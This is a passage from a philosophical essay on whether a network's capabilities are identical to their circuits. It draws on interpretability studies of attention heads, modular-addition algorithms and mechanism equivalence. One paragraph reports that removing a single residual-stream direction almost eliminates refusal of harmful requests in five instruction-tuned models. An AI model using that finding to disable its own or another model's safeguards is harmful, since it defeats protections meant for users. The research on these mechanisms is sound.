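The threshold matters because the number of heads a model needs changes whenever the success rate of the best set of a given size crosses it. At 0.9, all five Mistral models need two heads, but at 0.95, two of them need three. The contrast with GPT-2 small is less sensitive to the threshold, since its best pair succeeds less than half the time and every other model's best pair succeeds at least 90% of the time. However, GPT-2 small differs from the others in more than its seed. The Mistral models had their own training recipe, and they scale their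 attention scores differently in each layer. To see the effect of the seed alone, we have to compare the five Mistral models with each other, and the differences among them are smaller.

Circuit size can also change during training while accuracy barely changes. Between 200,000 and 400,000 training steps, the model with seed 21 preferred the right name in 98.5% to 99.2% of sentences. At five checkpoints in that period, its best pair of heads succeeded 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3% of the time. At a threshold of 0.95, the circuit size was therefore 2, then 3 at three checkpoints, then 2 again. It seems more sensible to say that the best pair became slightly less reliable for a while than that the ability itself changed. If the ability were identical to the smallest sufficient circuit, the model would have lost one ability, gained another and then perhaps recovered the original, with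 almost no change in its answers.

The circuits here are much smaller than the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, because the two studies used different criteria. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that could do most of the task with all the others disabled, whereas He and colleagues looked for heads that could change the answer while the rest of the network worked normally, and intervened only at the last word. The three heads that He and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads. Replacing their output is enough to change the answer, but these heads are not the whole base, because they couldn't do the task without the name-movers.

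The heads within a layer have no natural order, so it means little that the models use heads with different numbers. Layers do have an order, and the Mistral models use similar ones. Counting from zero, each of their sufficient pairs has one head in layer 8 and another in layer 10, or in layer 9 for one of the five models. The three heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 7 and 8. So the five Mistral runs may have reached broadly similar arrangements, even though their sizes differ at a threshold of 0.95.

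### How many interventions a claim needs

The best three heads in GPT-2 small beat the threshold of 0.9 by only half a percentage point. He and colleagues could compute the success rate exactly for their 2,048 pairs, but an experimenter usually has only a sample, which may give the wrong answer when the gap is so small. They therefore derived a lower bound on the number of interventions that anyone needs to establish a claim about a mechanism. Suppose we accept a probability of at most $\alpha$ of asserting the claim if it is false. A method that is sure to assert the claim eventually if it is true then needs, on average, at least

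$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions, where log is the natural logarithm. $D^*$ is the information distance, the average evidence that one intervention gives against the closest mechanism on which the claim would be false, if the experimenter plans the interventions as well as possible.

Consider the claim that some set of at most three units beats the threshold. The closest way for it to be false is for the best such set to succeed with probability exactly $\tau$. If that set really succeeds with probability $p$, then

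$$D^* = p\log\frac{p}{\tau} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\tau}.$$

In one of the recurrent networks, $p$ was 0.94 and $\tau$ was 0.9, so

$$D^* = 0.94\log\frac{0.94}{0.90} + 0.06\log\frac{0.06}{0.10} \approx 0.01023.$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, $\log(1/\alpha)$ is about 2.996, so the bound is 2.996/0.01023, or about 293 interventions. The method that He and colleagues devised took a median of 1,280.

The number of interventions needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap between the success rate and the threshold. Halving the gap from 0.04 to 0.02 raises the bound from 293 to about 1,260. In GPT-2 small, where the gap is about 0.005, establishing that three heads are enough took a median of 93,916 interventions. In the model with seed 81, whose best pair exceeds the threshold by 0.075, establishing that two heads are enough took 391.

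Researchers more often measure success on a batch of prompts and take the circuit size directly from the result. He and colleagues tested this practice on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It led them to accept the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and still 16% of the time with 2,000. Small differences in reported circuit size between two networks may therefore be due to sampling error.

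He and colleagues also applied their method to seven larger models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, where they couldn't test every set of heads. Before testing each claim, they wrote it down along with how much testing they expected it to need. They established 220 of the 223 claims they tested. The clearest difference was among three Qwen2.5 models that had to name a country's capital. All three preferred the right capital to a wrong one at least 99.9% of the time. At a threshold of 0.9, the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion each needed three. The tests ruled out every smaller set of heads. In each of the models that needed three, ruling out the pairs took more than 100,000 interventions.

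### When behaviour gives no evidence

If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. He and colleagues constructed two systems that nobody could tell apart with a certain behavioural test, however often they repeated it. Each system has four units that can be on or off, and the test is to set the first unit and read an output unit two steps later. One system is a recurrent network in which every unit reads the other three and should come on if an odd number of them were on, but the units are noisy and get this right with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The other is a chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it, correctly with a probability of about 0.697.

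In the recurrent network, the starting state of each unit other than the first reaches the output by two routes, and the two influences cancel, so the output depends only on the first unit's starting state and noise. A unit's fidelity is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability that the unit is right. The fidelities multiply, giving 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70, or about 0.155. The chain copies the input twice, with a fidelity of about 0.394 each time, and 0.394 × 0.394 is also about 0.155. In both systems, the output therefore matches the input with a probability of (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 57.8%.

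An observer who records a single interior unit can tell the systems apart with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The systems also differ in integrated information, which measures how much of a system's power over its own states the least damaging cut would remove. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain.

These two systems are the kind of pair that the objection to type identity requires. Both are disposed to return the input two steps later with a probability of about 57.8%, but their bases are plainly different. Their outputs don't match after one step or three, but Heil can't treat the shared disposition as two properties that share an imprecise name, because its description specifies the delay and the probability.

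He and colleagues prove that such twins always exist for networks of this type. For any fixed number of steps, one can make a copy of a recurrent network's units for each step and connect each copy only to the next. The resulting network has no loops but produces the same outputs at the end. So another system could have the same disposition to produce those outputs, with a different base. The argument from Kripke's rigid designators requires only that this is possible, but the proof doesn't show how often training produces such pairs.

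### Four tasks in three larger models

The models from Stanford's Mistral project had the same training data and architecture. In a preprint, Xu compared three models with less in common: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Each uses about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE has seven billion in total, but as a mixture of experts, it sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. OLMo and OLMoE were trained on similar collections of text, and Pythia on a different one.

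Xu tested the models on four tasks: the indirect-object task, completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year (greater-than), continuing sequences such as the days of the week (successor), and recalling which city a person lives in after reading about two people (variable binding). Xu selected groups of heads by what they attend to and replaced their outputs with averages. As a control, Xu did the same to ten randomly chosen sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in each layer as the original group.

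The next table gives the results for the indirect-object task. The first row shows how often the model's top prediction was the right name, and the other rows show the change in percentage points after ablation. The controls are averages over the ten random choices, with standard deviations.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
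| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random control for name-movers | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random control for S-inhibition | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

Pythia depends most on previous-token heads, OLMo on S-inhibition heads and OLMoE on name-movers. The controls support the results for OLMo and OLMoE. In OLMo, Xu first compared the S-inhibition heads with one random choice of heads, which happened to improve accuracy, and Xu therefore called the difference infinite. With ten random choices, the S-inhibition heads still have about five times the average effect of the random heads. The result for OLMo's name-movers is less convincing, because their effect is within one standard deviation of the control.

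Xu's tables include no ten-choice control for the previous-token heads, whose ablation has the largest effect, an 82-point loss in Pythia. A control matters because these heads are in fairly early layers, and damage to early layers can disrupt everything that follows. When Xu ablated five random heads in OLMo's first layer, accuracy on the successor task fell by 57.5 points on average. Ablating the five heads selected for that task lowered it by 80.5 points, so much of their apparent importance may have come from their position.

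The measure also affects which heads look important. OLMoE scores the right name higher than the other one in 99.6% of sentences, but in about 41% some other word, such as a function word, scores higher than both. The 26-point improvement from ablating its previous-token heads might therefore depend more on whether it produces a name at all than on which name scores higher. Ablating its S-inhibition heads hardly changed how often the right name came first, but it cut the average logit difference between the names from 3.95 to 0.95, so by that measure these heads matter in OLMoE too.

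In Pythia, the previous-token heads lie in layers 1 to 7, and the name-movers and S-inhibition heads in layers 8 to 13. Xu calls these an early route and a late route. Ablating the name-movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, which Xu takes to mean that the early heads had already determined the answer. But if the early heads alone determined the answer, ablating the late S-inhibition heads shouldn't have lowered accuracy by 33 points. When Xu ablated the name-movers and the S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the average logit difference went from +4.00 to −0.47, so on average the model slightly favoured the wrong name.

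Xu calls the late route functionally redundant and suggests that it could drive the prediction by itself, but the ablations don't establish this. If either route were enough, removing the other should have done little damage, yet removing either one did serious damage. The results fit a single process with early and late stages at least as well as they fit two sufficient mechanisms. Showing that Pythia has two such mechanisms, which would bear on token identity, would require finding conditions in which each works without the other.

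The comparison covers twelve cases, four tasks in each of three models. Xu claims that no two cases share the same main cause with an effect of comparable size. Variable binding fits this claim poorly, because previous-token heads are the most important group in both OLMo and OLMoE, where ablating them lowers the score by 32 and 38 points respectively. Many of the other differences are between tasks, and it isn't surprising that a model uses different means to find a later year and to continue a list of weekdays, so the evidence for multiple realisation has to come from comparing the models on the same task.

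Even then, the models need to have the same capability. They don't for variable binding, where the top prediction was right 49% of the time in Pythia, 79% in OLMo and 91% in OLMoE. Greater-than gives the cleanest comparison, since all three models scored 99.6%. Xu chose five heads in each model that attend strongly to the starting year. Ablating them lowered the score by 69 points in Pythia, less than one in OLMo and about five in OLMoE, while the random controls had almost no effect in any model. OLMo may use other heads or have enough spare ones to compensate, but it doesn't depend on its five heads as Pythia does.

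The study includes only one training run of each large model, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from the architecture, the training text or chance. Xu notes that another run of Pythia might have depended on a different type of head. We also can't infer that the three models follow different procedures for the indirect-object task, because all four types of head appear in the circuit in GPT-2 small. The models may use similar parts and depend on them to different degrees.

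### Whether GPT-2 small can do the task

Xu concludes that GPT-2 can't do the indirect-object task, but He and colleagues report 99.6% accuracy for GPT-2 small. If Xu's conclusion were true of GPT-2 small, that network wouldn't share this ability with the five Mistral models.

Differences in scoring explain part of the disagreement. He and colleagues count an answer as right if the right name scores higher than the other name, even if some other word scores higher than both. Xu's stricter measure requires the right name to score higher than every other word, which it does in only 13% of sentences for GPT-2. But scoring can't explain why Xu's other figure, 57%, is so far below 99.6%, since both measure how often the right name scores higher than the other name.

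The prompts also differ. He et al. used twelve templates and 149 names, while Xu used one template and 42 names, some of which GPT-2 may split into more than one token. However, Xu's template is almost the same as the standard sentence about Mary and John, so many names would have to be split to bring the figure down to 57%.

The most likely explanation is that Xu tested a different network. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), lists its "GPT-2 124M" as trained with the nanoGPT code on the FineWeb-10B collection of web text. That model has GPT-2 small's architecture but not OpenAI's released weights. The preprint with the 57% figure doesn't specify which weights it used, so this isn't certain. If it did use the nanoGPT model, the results don't conflict, since one network can have an ability that another with the same architecture lacks. The Mistral models show how much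 training matters, since the one with seed 21 preferred the right name in only 80.7% of sentences after 25,000 steps. This is a problem for the proposal to identify a capability with one circuit per architecture, because the architecture doesn't determine whether a network has the capability.

### Mechanisms that recur

Some apparent differences between networks may come from the methods researchers use to find circuits. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, point out that adding, removing or replacing a few examples can change the circuit a method finds, even when the network stays the same. They therefore run the method on many random selections of the examples and keep only the components it consistently includes. On language tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections and were at least as accurate.

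Before concluding that two networks have different circuits, one should check how much the circuit found in each network changes with the examples used. He and colleagues avoid part of this problem in the six smaller language models by testing every head and every pair of heads, although their results could still depend on the templates. Xu's controls instead test whether arbitrary heads in the same layers would have mattered as much.

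Experiments also give direct evidence that different networks develop similar mechanisms. When a token A reappears in a text, induction heads attend to the token B that followed it earlier and help the model predict B again. Xu looked for these heads in models with different architectures and training texts, ranging from 51 million parameters to OLMoE's 7 billion. In every model, ablating a group of three to six such heads did much more damage than ablating random heads in the same layers. In the three larger models, the induction and previous-token circuits also appeared at a similar time, within the first 2.1% of training.

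This is good evidence that a type of head recurs, but the test is narrow. Xu tested the larger models on sequences of random tokens, where their baseline scores were only between 1% and 5%. That is well above chance for such a large vocabulary, but it means the ablations removed an ability that was already weak. There may also be few other ways for attention heads to copy what followed an earlier token. Multiple realisation is more likely to appear in tasks that a network could solve in several ways.

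Xu also trained a 51-million-parameter model with six different seeds to recall a code word from earlier in a text. All six runs learned the task, but with different heads. In one run, ablating four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while ablating four random heads in that layer had no effect. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so the runs could still share a mechanism.

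Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that the indirect-object circuit also recurs to some extent in GPT-2 medium. Name-movers are important in both OLMoE and GPT-2 small, although the two models have quite different architectures.

Refusal is an example from larger models. Earlier research suggested that a model's refusal of harmful requests often depends on one direction in the residual stream, a particular pattern across the numbers that make up the stream. He et al. tested this in five instruction-tuned models that had refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests. When they removed one direction from the residual stream, no model refused more than 1.4% of harmful requests. When they added such a direction, each model refused at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The direction had to be found separately for each model, so the five models' mechanisms share a general form.

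## When two circuits count as the same base

We could say the five instruction-tuned models share one mechanism for refusing, because each has a direction that controls refusal, or that they have five mechanisms, because each model has its own direction. The count depends on grain, meaning how finely we describe a mechanism or a capability. Anyone who claims that one capability has several kinds of base has chosen a grain, and a critic can object that the choice was unfair.

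### A coarse function and a fine mechanism

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, a type is multiply realisable if tokens of two or more distinct types could realise its tokens. This definition doesn't specify when two types are distinct. Some defenders of type identity reply that the argument from multiple realisation depends on accepting our present classifications of mental and physical states, and that better ones might match one to one.

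William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale gave a well-known version of this reply in 1999. Hilary Putnam had argued that humans and octopuses can both be hungry although their brains are very different. Bechtel and Mundale objected that he described hunger so coarsely that almost any animal that seeks food has it, but described brains so finely that almost any two species differ. Human and octopus hunger would differ too if we described hunger as finely as brains, since the two animals look for food in different ways. If we instead described brains as coarsely as hunger, we might find the same kind of brain state in both. Neuroscientists already do something like this when they give a brain area the same name in several species.

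The objection applies easily to networks. The description "can identify indirect objects" covers models that make different mistakes, while a list of attention heads separates models that differ in only one head. One could fix the mismatch by splitting the capability into narrower ones, as Heil does with elasticity, or by describing the circuits more loosely.

Even if we describe a capability and its mechanism in equal detail, the two descriptions needn't match one to one. It is also unclear what equal detail would mean, because we have no common scale for comparing "adds correctly" with "uses two heads, in layers 8 and 10". We need a way to tell which differences between mechanisms matter.

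### Corkscrews

Lawrence Shapiro proposed in 2000 that two devices realise a kind in different ways only if they do its job differently. Steel and aluminium corkscrews don't meet this test, because both metals do the job by being rigid. A waiter's corkscrew, with its single lever, and a winged corkscrew, with its pair of toothed arms, are better candidates because they pull the cork out differently. Shapiro added that if two devices do work differently, there may be little to say about both except that they remove corks.

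In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro turned this idea into four conditions. In terms of networks, they come to roughly this:

1. The two networks belong to the same kind when we classify them by what they do.
2. They belong to different kinds when we classify them by how they work.
3. The features that put them in different kinds under condition 2 are among those that enable them to do what they both do.
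4. The difference between the mechanisms is more than the ordinary variation we expect among things that do the same job, such as one being slightly more accurate.

The third condition rules out many differences between circuits. For example, two runs may put the same kind of head in different places within a layer, but its position there contributes nothing to the answer. The fourth could rule out the parity networks, if they differ only in how many units share the signal. But applying either condition requires knowing how the networks work, which researchers understand in most detail for a small arithmetic task.

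### The Clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around when they reach a fixed modulus $p$, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 12, 9 + 5 is 2. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2, to add modulo a prime number. According to *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), the network was trained on only 30% of the possible pairs but eventually answered all the others correctly. Networks often memorise the training pairs long before they generalise to new ones. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

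Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network used trigonometry. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this method the Clock and reported a different one, the Pizza. Both methods start by placing each number $a$ on a circle, at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The frequency $k$ is the number of times we go around the circle in counting from 0 to $p$. On an ordinary clock, $p$ is 12, $k$ is 1 and $w$ is 30°.

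The Clock adds the two angles. A network can't read an angle off a point directly, but it can multiply coordinates and use the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb.$$

It then scores each possible answer $c$ by how close $c$ lies to the resulting point:

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos wc + \sin(w(a+b))\sin wc = \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The score is highest, at 1, when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$.

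For 9 + 5, the angles are 270° and 150°, so the points are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5). The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°, which is the position of 2.

### The Pizza

The Pizza doesn't multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. It takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle unless the numbers are equal. By another pair of identities, the midpoint is

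$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint's distance from the centre is therefore $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, and it lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the answer. Midpoints on opposite sides of the centre can belong to the same answer. For example, the midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 30° and the one for 7 + 7 is at 210°, but both sums are 2 modulo 12. Each answer has two opposite slices of the circle, which is where the name comes from.

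To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle. For a midpoint $(x, y)$ at distance $r$ and angle $\theta$, it can do this approximately with absolute values:

$$|x| - |y| \approx r\cos 2\theta, \qquad \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt{2}} \approx r\sin 2\theta.$$

These networks can easily compute absolute values. Their neurons output any positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero, so the outputs of two neurons with opposite inputs add up to the absolute value of either input. Zhong and colleagues found similar but more complicated circuits in trained networks.

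For 9 + 5, the midpoint of (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is (−0.43, −0.25), which is 0.5 from the centre, at 210°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is 60° after a full turn, so the answer is again 2. The approximation gives the point (0.18, 0.35), at about 63°, which is still closer to 2 than to any other number.

If the doubling were exact, the score for an answer $c$ would be

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

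This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The next table applies both formulas to four sums that equal 2 modulo 12.

| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Clock's score for 1 or 3 | Pizza's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

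The Clock's lead over the nearest wrong answers is the same for all four sums, but the Pizza's lead shrinks as the inputs move apart. In the last row the inputs are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and the Pizza gives every answer a score of zero. No later step could recover the right answer from the midpoint, because 11 + 5 has the same midpoint but a different answer, 4.

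Other frequencies don't solve the problem with 10 + 4 modulo 12. If $k$ is odd, 10 and 4 are still opposite. If $k$ is even, they land on the same point, but 2 and 8 then share a point too, so the network can't distinguish the correct answer, 2, from 8. The problem is smaller with a prime modulus such as 59, which Zhong and colleagues used, because no two numbers are exactly opposite, and numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency are closer together at another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one of its circles, it answered only 32.8% of sums correctly. With three circles it reached 91.4%, and the whole network got every sum right.

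### Telling the networks apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply information from the two inputs, and the other had attention fixed to give both inputs constant weight. Two measurements suggested that the first used the Clock and the second used the Pizza.

The first was gradient symmetry, which compares the effects on a score of making the same small change to the representation of $a$ or of $b$. In the Pizza, the effects are the same because only the sum of the two representations matters. In the Clock, the effect of changing either representation depends on the other, so the two effects generally differ. The average similarity was 99.4% with fixed attention and 33.4% with ordinary attention.

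The other measure was distance irrelevance, which is how much the right answer's score varies among sums whose inputs are the same distance apart, relative to its variation over all sums. A low value means the distance between the inputs largely determines the score, as it does in the Pizza. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

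The two networks share the disposition to answer all 3,481 sums modulo 59 correctly, but they differ in others. Their scores follow different patterns, and they respond differently to damage. With only one circle left, the network with fixed attention got every sum wrong when its inputs were certain distances apart, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance.

Bechtel and Mundale could take this as support, since a finer description of what the networks do separates them, just as a finer description of their mechanisms does. But the networks could still share a capability, since "answers every sum modulo 59 correctly" is a precise description that is true of both. Polger and Shapiro's third condition also seems to hold, because one method gets its answers by multiplying coordinates and the other by taking absolute values. This difference in method causes the difference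 in confidence, so it is hard to dismiss the case as two networks using the same method with unequal success.

### One algorithm behind both?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after a theorem about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

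A network can narrow down the candidates in a similar way with circles of different frequencies, even though a prime modulus has no smaller factors. Modulo 59, the neighbours of 0 on the circle with frequency 17 are 7 and 52, because 17 × 7 is one more than twice 59. On the circle with frequency 3, its neighbours are 20 and 39. Suppose one group of neurons favours 52, 0 and 7 as the answer and another favours 39, 0 and 20. The only answer both groups favour is 0. McCracken and colleagues call these sets of neighbours approximate cosets. They show mathematically that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

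Their evidence comes from networks with one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' architectures. Most first-layer neurons responded to the inputs roughly as a sum of two waves of the same frequency, one in $a$ and one in $b$. Replacing neurons with fitted waves of this kind, and with more complex waves in the later layers of transformers, didn't reduce the network's accuracy over a wide range of training settings. The number of frequencies grew with the modulus about as the mathematics predicts.

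However, McCracken and colleagues accept that quite different circuits can carry out the abstract algorithm. They compare it to breadth-first search, a procedure for exploring a set of connected points, which programmers can write using different data structures. Their result therefore still allows multiple realisation, but it adds a level between the capability and the circuits at which the two networks count as the same.

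In a second paper by several of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) deny that the two architectures learn different circuits at all. They analysed groups of neurons in networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that the inputs to those neurons formed a filled disc in both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza. Averaging two points on a circle produces a filled disc, whereas the Clock should have produced only the rim. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

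They also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. The two attention architectures gave very similar distributions, with a discrepancy of 0.034 on a scale where 0 means identical. But this result looks less decisive alongside those in their appendix, where the same two architectures differed by 0.775 on gradient symmetry, which they label a very strong difference, and by 0.21 on distance irrelevance. They stress that neither measure separates the architectures in every case. That is a good reason to avoid sorting every network into one of two types, but it doesn't justify calling the architectures nearly the same. They also found that, with trainable attention, some first-layer neurons carried an extra signal of the kind the Clock computes.

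Most likely, networks with ordinary attention often mix the two methods. Zhong and colleagues had already suggested this after gradually increasing attention strength from none to full, which produced some networks between the two types. They also found that only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

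*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) argues that Nanda and colleagues didn't explain how the MLP computes scores of the required form, and that showing a network uses one algorithm rather than another would take much more validation. Researchers haven't settled on one description since. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the Clock and the Pizza as proof that one task has several algorithmic solutions, but also cites work that unifies them.

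Modular addition provides a clearer example of two different bases, even if no trained network uses a pure Clock. A network has the ability to answer the training pairs both before and after it groks, but it first relies on memorized answers and later computes them using trigonometry. A description general enough to cover both mechanisms would convey little more than that something in the network produces the right answers.

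### The same method in more neurons

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, produced circuits that differ but use the same method. They trained networks to add modulo 31 and varied the learning rule, which determines how training changes the weights. All the rules that led to grokking produced the same trigonometric computation, and checks ruled out the Pizza algorithm. But the number of neurons that carried out the computation varied greatly.

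Under a standard learning rule, some neurons received a much weaker learning signal than others and ended up with little influence on the output. When Sager and colleagues gave every neuron in the first hidden layer an equally strong signal, the effective number of neurons rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256. This number depends on how evenly influence is spread, so a strong neuron and a very weak one together count as little more than one. Accuracy on new sums fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. Switching rules after a network had grokked also spread out its existing circuit, while accuracy stayed above 95%.

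By Polger and Shapiro's test, this is probably not multiple realisation. The extra neurons do the same kind of work as the others, just as a thicker rope holds a load in the same way as a thin one. The number of neurons still affects what the networks are disposed to do. Networks with spread-out circuits coped better when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random, whereas those with concentrated circuits learned subtraction about twice as fast. An engineer concerned about damage would therefore have reason to classify the two circuits as different kinds, but someone interested only in how they add would not.

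### When the words change but the task doesn't

Grain also matters when researchers search the same trained network for a circuit more than once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the circuit found for a task depended on how common the words in the prompt were. Each prompt contained five words, then a target word and ten unrelated words, then the first five words again. The model had to continue with the target. The researchers divided words into four bands by their frequency in the model's training text and added a mixed control condition.

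An automated method found each circuit by removing connections whose loss changed the model's output by less than a set amount. Three runs per condition on each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. The circuits differed between word-frequency bands, and those for rare words were consistently larger, which might suggest that the models have special mechanisms for rare words.

Further tests gave evidence against this. Connections the method had selected for only one band generally helped with words from the other bands too. In the four larger models, the connections common to most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also showed that the models' internal representations could be swapped between bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch "phantom specialization". Their explanation is that a network often has several routes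 for the same information, so the method can remove any of several connections, and small differences in the input determine which ones it keeps.

The swaps and the common core are stronger evidence than the transfer between bands. If a network had two separate mechanisms that both worked for all words, a circuit containing either one would transfer, so transfer alone can't show that there is only one mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one cue by copying from the prompt and another by answering from memory. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six.

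Their conclusion applies only at the level of detail they examined. They compared connections between whole components, so they could have missed specialisation among features within a component. They also changed the input in a way that leaves the task the same. They discuss work by Franco and colleagues on the indirect-object task, where different sentence templates gave systematically different circuits, and a name-mover head could carry different signals while keeping its general role. Those differences may be real, since the templates vary things like the order of the names. Franco and colleagues didn't test whether the circuits transfer between templates.

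### A definition of sameness

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a general definition of equivalence between interpretations, which are descriptions of the steps by which a network does a task. An implementation of an interpretation is any network that the description fits. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. The paper also defines approximate equivalence, which measures how far an implementation of either interpretation is from the nearest implementation of the other.

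The definition works only relative to a level of description. At one extreme, an interpretation is a single step from input to output, and every network with the same outputs implements it. The Clock, the Pizza and a memorised table would then all be one mechanism. At the other extreme, the interpretation is the complete circuit in every detail, and any difference in the weights creates a new mechanism. Sun and Toneva distinguish interpretations from algorithms because they hold that a definition independent of any level leads to absurd results.

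They also devised a test that doesn't require knowing the interpretations. They make variants of each of two networks by altering components that play no part in the task, then check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The score, called congruity, is close to 0 if the variant's are nearly always closer, and 1 if the other network's are closer just as often.

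To check congruity against known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two relied on counting. They made 100 networks for each procedure. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting procedures, and averaged 0.01 between a sorting network and a counting network. Whether two sorting procedures count as the same mechanism therefore depends on where we set the threshold, but sorting and counting count as different mechanisms under any reasonable threshold.

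They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. The result is some evidence that the ability has two kinds of base at this level of detail. But models in a family also share an architecture and training text, which could make their representations alike for reasons unrelated to the task. The test also compares representations only by how well a linear map turns one into the other, so it might count two networks as different when they follow the same steps but encode them differently.

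### Whether grain can be fixed first

Sun and Toneva's extreme cases show that no grain of description is uniquely correct for a network. Someone has to choose one, and the choice could be circular, because a defender of type identity might pick a coarse grain just to make circuits match, or an opponent a fine one just to keep them apart.

We can instead specify the capability first, by its task, conditions and standard of success, which all the theories of dispositions allow, and then ask which features of each network enable it to meet that standard. The reasoning about modular addition didn't depend on whether an ability is the same property as its base. On this approach, memory and trigonometry are different bases for answering the training pairs, and so are a pure Clock and a pure Pizza, if networks ever learn both. The same trigonometric method counts as one base whether it uses 154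 or 254 neurons, unless the standard of success includes surviving damage. What we want to know still affects the result, but it does so through the description of the capability, which everyone can see.

What we conclude from a difference between bases depends on which theory we accept. On Shoemaker's principle, properties with different total causal roles are different properties. Someone who combines this principle with type identity has to say that the Clock and Pizza networks have different abilities, since they respond differently to damage. The higher-order theorist says they have one ability with two bases. Further measurement of the circuits would not settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept every result.

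A defender of type identity could instead identify the ability with carrying out McCracken and colleagues' abstract algorithm. This would group the Clock with the Pizza but exclude the memorised table, which also gives right answers. Carrying out the algorithm also just means having some mechanism that narrows down the answer frequency by frequency. That is a higher-order property, which different circuits can realise, so this move would concede much to opponents of type identity.

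## One network with several sufficient mechanisms

Most objections to type identity rest on comparing two things that share a disposition, such as a rubber band and a metal rod. Mumford's token identity avoids these objections because it identifies each thing's disposition only with that thing's own basis. On this view, a particular glass's fragility is its molecular structure, and GPT-2 small's ability with names is its circuit. Other fragile things and other networks can have different bases.

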